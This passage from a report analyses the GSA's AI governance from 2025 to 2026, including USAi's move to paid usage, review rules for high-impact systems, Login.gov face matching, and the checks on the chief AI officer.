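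In May, Whitman said "fundamentally, we don't know" what return the government got from giving everyone a chatbot, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026). He described an "inertia problem" in which agencies don't want to buy everyone a license just to try a tool, but can't tell what it is worth without a trial. GSA intended free access to provide the missing data.

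The data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users. Whitman concluded that agencies should pay for what they consume instead of buying a flat-rate license for each person. He also said they needed central control of API use because it "can get out of hand real quick". These are sound lessons about cost, but they don't address the tool's value. An employee may use a chatbot all day without finishing more work, or save a week with a single request. To measure the benefit, GSA would need to compare the time or quality of similar work done with and without the tool.

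GSA began charging before it had publicly answered that question. It had paid for USAi from a fund that receives money from Congress, and a spokesperson said fees would let the agency invest in security and meet demand without relying only on that money. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that on 1 September 2026 GSA's website listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". According to an undated USAi notice, the free trial had ended and GSA was still setting the rates.

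Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, made the case for the paid service in October. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), he said GSA could spare agencies months of security approvals and trials by doing the "boring work" of buying and testing. His argument was close to Whitman's original one about duplication. The plan for a short-lived service had changed more. In February, Whitman had said the official launch might come in 2027, though he still welcomed the prospect of a better product replacing USAi.

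OneGov agreements were also moving toward usage-based pricing. GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, expected to start on 1 October 2026, that gave agencies a 50% discount on consumption-based pricing. Later that month it agreed to a 40% discount on usage of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). An agency that pays for each use has more reason to ask whether the tool is worth the money than one that pays a dollar a year. But because USAi charges a platform fee, an agency that already knows which model it wants also has a reason to buy directly from the vendor and skip the platform, where it could have consulted GSA's tests.

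## September 2025 to December 2026: controls on high-impact AI

In September 2025, GSA began offering Grok to other agencies and completed the two documents OMB required on GSA's own use of AI. The AI strategy, dated 30 September, is marked "Prepared by: Zachary Whitman", while the compliance plan lists no author.

### Three tiers of AI

Whitman's strategy groups GSA's AI into three tiers. The first is the general chatbot on USAi, which every employee can use to draft documents, write code or look up a policy. The second is programs that call a language model through USAi's API. One might draft procurement documents or correct errors in a large dataset. Another might help a contracting officer by compiling the relevant regulations, checking the inputs and recommending what to do. The third is AI embedded in existing tools, such as face matching in Login.gov, the routing of IT tickets, writing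 features in office software and energy forecasts for buildings.

The strategy's tiers are a poor guide to risk, although it describes them as a progression from low-risk services for everyone to high-impact applications. Face matching, which can keep someone out of a government website, is in the same tier as energy forecasts. The chatbot tier includes pilots that answer questions from the public, and an assistant for contracting officers could influence which company wins federal work. The safeguards depend on whether a use counts as high-impact, regardless of its tier.

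### What a high-impact system has to pass

GSA's compliance plan sets three conditions before a high-impact system goes into use. The people responsible for the system must complete an AI impact statement and submit a test plan that covers real-world conditions and "contestability", meaning that people can challenge a result. For Login.gov, realistic tests would presumably include selfies taken on cheap phones in bad light. The chief AI officer or a designee must also evaluate the system independently.

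After launch, staff have to monitor the system and set thresholds for human review, which could include a sudden rise in rejected selfies. They must also deal with new risks, complete AI training and have procedures for checking the system's decisions and stepping in. The public is supposed to get a plain-language notice in the system's interface, in disclosure statements and in the inventory.

The strategy is inconsistent about which AI systems need these checks. One passage requires impact statements and real-world tests for all systems before production, but another, like the compliance plan, requires them only for high-impact systems. The narrower version is more plausible because it matches M-25-21 and because the broader one would require an impact statement for every help-desk chatbot.

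GSA exempts AI that it is only evaluating for a possible purchase, AI it examines because the provider may face regulatory enforcement, and AI for research and development. The research exemption could become a loophole in an agency that runs many pilots. GSA's internal directive of November 2025 limits that risk somewhat by treating "production-intent" systems like systems already in production, which would make it harder for an office to pass off a nearly finished product as research.

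The plan also allows waivers, on the same grounds as OMB's memo. An office must now send its request to the chief AI officer as well as the governance board, renamed the EDGE Board. GSA tracks waivers centrally and reassesses them every year, and the chief AI officer can revoke them. GSA had issued none when it published the plan. If a high-impact system does not comply with the rules after launch, the board and the chief information officer's staff can order it shut down.

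### Privacy and security review

Under the strategy, the chief AI officer, the chief information security officer, the chief privacy officer and the data governance leads jointly review every AI system in production or intended for production, including those that are not high-impact. A joint review can catch problems that one office would miss. For example, the security chief might consider stored selfies well protected, while the privacy chief might ask why GSA needs to keep them.

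Staff must register a dataset in GSA's central data catalog if they use it to design, train, test or run AI. They may use sensitive data only with explicit clearance and a valid authorization to operate.

Under the strategy, adding AI to an existing IT tool triggers a new authorization. In principle, this closes a gap in the 2024 arrangements, under which a vendor could have added an AI feature to approved software without anyone filing a request. The rule still depends on someone noticing the new feature. GSA's November directive requires system owners to register significant changes and tells ordinary users to report AI that they believe the owner has not registered. But for AI that GSA buys, the directive excludes common commercial products whose main purpose isn't AI. A new transcription feature in meeting software may therefore fall outside the directive even though the strategy calls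 for reauthorization.

After a security or privacy incident involving AI, staff must resubmit the use case for reassessment within "strict timelines". The strategy doesn't give those timelines or specify whether staff must switch the system off in the meantime.

### What GSA kept from the 2024 plan

GSA reused much of its 2024 compliance plan. The passages on waivers, shutdowns, audits, record-keeping and the inventory are nearly word for word the same. GSA also kept a heading about "safety-impacting or rights-impacting" AI, the two categories that OMB had abolished.

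In 2024, GSA was still working out how to monitor AI's behavior. A year later, it described that work in almost the same words, even though it had given its whole staff a chatbot in between. The strategy is more positive and describes detailed usage data from USAi that can reveal bias or unusual behavior. Both accounts could be true if GSA could monitor its own platform but not the AI in its other systems.

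The biggest change is to the AI Safety Team's purpose. The 2024 plan made the team responsible for ensuring "safe and ethical use" and described how it would assess each proposal, including the steward's role. Under the 2025 plan, the team's purpose is to "facilitate the effective integration and utilization" of AI. It still reviews use cases and monitors their impact, but it is now also responsible for finding new opportunities to use AI, training staff and promoting investment in American-developed products. The 2025 plan doesn't mention the steward.

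The safeguards for affected people changed less than the move from M-24-10 to M-25-21 would suggest. GSA's plan adds requirements for what it calls "higher-impact" AI. Before using such a system, staff must look for discrimination, reduce it and assess the effects on legally protected groups. They must also test the system with users and invite comments. Once the system is running, they must keep checking for discrimination, notify people the system negatively affects and give them a way to escalate the problem. People should also be able to opt out where practicable.

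OMB's new memo, M-25-21, no longer requires agencies to notify people of adverse decisions or give them a general right to opt out, so GSA promised more than it had to. But GSA doesn't define "higher-impact", a category that isn't in M-25-21, so it is unclear which systems must meet the extra requirements. The November directive, which binds GSA's staff, requires reviewers to assess bias and comply with civil rights rules, but it doesn't spell out the duties to notify people and let them opt out. GSA could probably drop those duties without violating M-25-21, and anyone who wanted to enforce them would have little to rely on.

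| Matter | 2024 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Working group's purpose | Safe and ethical use | Effective integration of AI, alongside review |
| Waiver request goes to | Governance board | Chief AI officer and governance board |
| Monitoring of AI behavior | Strategy in development | Strategy still in development |
| Discrimination, notice and opt-out | OMB required them for rights-impacting AI | GSA keeps them for undefined "higher-impact" AI |
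| Shutdown | Board and chief information officer's staff | Same |

### Login.gov's face matching

Login.gov lets people use one account to sign in to many federal websites. Its AI scans an uploaded identity document for signs of forgery, compares the photo on the document with the applicant's selfie, and checks that the selfie shows a live person. GSA calls the photo comparison "one-to-one" matching in its 2025 inventory, meaning that the software compares only those two images and doesn't search a database for a face.

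The software can accept an impostor, who may then get access to someone else's tax or benefit records. It can also reject the right person, who then has to find another way to prove who they are. When such rejections are more common in one demographic group, that group has a harder time reaching public services.

In the 2024 podcast, Whitman praised GSA's equity study of face matching, and the strategy he prepared a year later lists Login.gov as a high-impact use. According to the strategy, extra testing, human review and continuous monitoring protect privacy and prevent discrimination. But the inventory's public table doesn't mention the equity study or give the software's error rates, overall or by group, so readers can't use the table to check whether those measures work.

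GSA's earlier inventory had a column showing whether each use affected rights or safety. The 2025 web table, last updated on 28 April 2026, has no equivalent column for high-impact AI, though GSA also offers the inventory as a data file.

Outside data make GSA's classification of Login.gov less certain. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the data that OMB collected from 41 agencies. It lists 12 agencies with such systems, and GSA is not one of them, but the numbers for those 12 add up to only 443. Login.gov could be one of the missing two. Or GSA may have decided that the system was not high-impact, as agencies did for 110 other systems that OMB presumed were. In that case, M-25-21 would require GSA to publish a summary of its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

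In 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that Login.gov did not fully follow the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, repeated that finding in *Identity Verification* (2024) and told GSA to address the guidelines, technical problems and lessons from its pilots. According to Legis1, 21 of the 24 large agencies in that review used Login.gov. Nine of them reported technical issues, and 12 cited the mismatch with NIST's guidelines.

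This criticism gave GSA a reason to use more AI. In the inventory, GSA states that NIST's guidelines effectively require AI for remote identity checks. According to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*, an independent assessor certified Login.gov's selfie-based service shortly before GAO published its report. The certificate is good evidence that the service met a federal standard for confidence in a person's identity, but it does not establish that the software works equally well for every group.

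According to Legis1, GSA later dealt with GAO's recommendations on the guidelines and pilots, but the one on technical issues remained open. In June 2025, GAO asked GSA to show that it tests Login.gov's data backups. GAO also reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, including GSA, relying partly on the inventories the agencies had submitted to OMB. These reviews covered identity standards, data protection and the spread of generative AI, but not whether GSA's reviewers catch a harmful AI system before launch.

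### Who checks the chief AI officer

GSA gives its chief AI officer a role at almost every stage. Under the November directive, the officer promotes AI across the agency, chairs the AI Safety Team, approves systems before production and issues waivers. Under the compliance plan, the officer or a designee also independently evaluates high-impact AI. The evaluator can be independent only in the sense of not having developed the system, and may still have an interest in seeing GSA adopt it.

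The directive also lets the officer set criteria for categories of AI that neither the team nor the board has to review. This is sensible for trivial tools, which would otherwise delay other reviews. It also means the officer helps decide which AI goes unreviewed, and the directive doesn't list any exempt categories that outsiders could check.

The strongest check is the EDGE Board, which makes the final decision on high-impact uses. It includes the general counsel and the heads of civil rights, privacy and information security, who have professional reasons to object when a system is unlawful or unsafe. The board also validates GSA's inventory, compliance plans and other reports to OMB, so it could catch a waiver that the officer left out of a report.

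GSA's documents are inconsistent about who leads that board. In the compliance plan, the deputy administrator is chair and the chief AI officer, who is also chief data officer, is co-chair. The directive lists the chief AI officer as chair in one passage and co-chair in another. The plan's version fits OMB's rules better and provides a stronger check, because a more senior official runs the meeting.

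Even so, the deputy administrator has reasons to favor adoption too. In June 2026, Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch said that 70% of GSA's workforce regularly used AI and that automation had freed up about 400,000 hours, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). This doesn't show that Lynch would approve an unsafe system, but both of the board's leaders are responsible for making AI succeed at GSA, so the board's independence depends heavily on its other members.

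The 2025 plan leaves unclear whether the officer needs the board's agreement to grant a waiver, because it keeps both of the 2024 plan's conflicting wordings. The directive uses only the looser one, "in coordination with relevant officials". GSA could settle this by adding one sentence that gives the board a veto. OMB's check is weaker because OMB learns of a waiver only after GSA has granted it.

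### New directives and an unclear deadline

GSA had promised to release a new directive, 2185.2, by 29 December 2025. It apparently never used that number, but on 4 November 2025 it revised the existing directive as 2185.1B. The revision implements M-25-21 and OMB's companion memo on buying AI, which was the purpose GSA had given for 2185.2, so GSA seems to have kept its promise in substance almost two months early.

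On 11 March 2026, GSA (2026) replaced that version with 2185.1C, which adds another OMB memo, M-26-04, to the rules it follows. One copy on GSA's websites has the title planned for 2185.2, *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*, and the other keeps the old title. Neither includes the detailed list of roles from 2185.1B. A copy of the strategy updated that May still gave the board the power to approve high-impact uses.

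The more important deadline was 3 April 2026, by which agencies had to document OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. FedScoop reported that the deadline led some agencies to change what they had disclosed about their AI. It is unclear whether GSA met the deadline. GSA updated its inventory page later in April, but the public table has no columns for tests, impact assessments or appeals.

Many other agencies gave little evidence of compliance. AI Analytics found that agencies had left the answers on safeguards blank for about seven in ten of the 445 high-impact systems. Only 45 systems had completed testing before deployment, 37 had an independent review in place and 16 had an established appeal process. A blank answer doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* cites an outside analysis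 that found that, as the deadline approached, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact systems had completed the required steps.

### What the 2025 inventory contains

GSA's list grew from 23 entries in December 2024 to 49 in the 2025 edition. Seventeen are deployed, three are pilots and 29 are still in development or acquisition. Most would help staff search documents, answer routine questions or process purchases. Two entries cite staff losses among the problems the AI is meant to help with: a tool that looks for prohibited items in GSA's online catalog and one that drafts auction descriptions from photos.

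The tool for routing IT help requests is still in the "pre-deployment" stage, which strengthens the case that GSA's June 2024 post about it was premature.

Some unfinished projects could become more sensitive than an office chatbot. One tool would predict which suppliers pose financial, legal or geopolitical risks. If officials used its output as a principal basis for excluding a company from federal work, it could qualify as high-impact. Another tool would analyze public comments on proposed regulations. A summary that left out an unusual but important objection could influence a rule without anyone noticing, even if an official read every summary.

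The inventory also describes some commercial products in less detail than others. OMB decided it was not feasible to require a separate report for every use of off-the-shelf software, so it told agencies to certify certain common uses by 22 December 2025 instead. GSA publishes a separate list for off-the-shelf products.

### From "safety" to "oversight" to "super intelligence"

GSA renamed the AI Safety Team the AI Oversight Committee between November 2025, when directive 2185.1B still used the old name, and 11 May 2026, the date of an updated copy of the strategy and compliance plan. An October 2025 printout of Whitman's strategy has the old name. The updated copy has the new name but still gives the strategy's date as 30 September 2025, so a reader could easily conclude that the committee already had that name when GSA adopted the strategy. The description of the committee's work stayed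 essentially the same.

In October 2026, GSA replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", on much of its website. The term usually refers to AI that far surpasses human abilities, but GSA applied it to the ordinary tools it already used. GSA's *SI governance* (2026), last updated on 16 October, lists a Chief SI Officer, an SI Governance Board and an SI Oversight Committee with much the same duties as before. Some links on the page still use "AI". The Pentagon also renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to GovCIO Media & Research. There is no public evidence that Whitman chose either name.

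GSA's new contract clause for AI purchases came out the same month. GSA's internal reviewers can reject a product, but the agency needs a contract term to make a vendor hand over information or protect agency data. The November 2025 directive had already required the chief AI officer to work with purchasing officials on terms for privacy, moving data between systems and making products work together.
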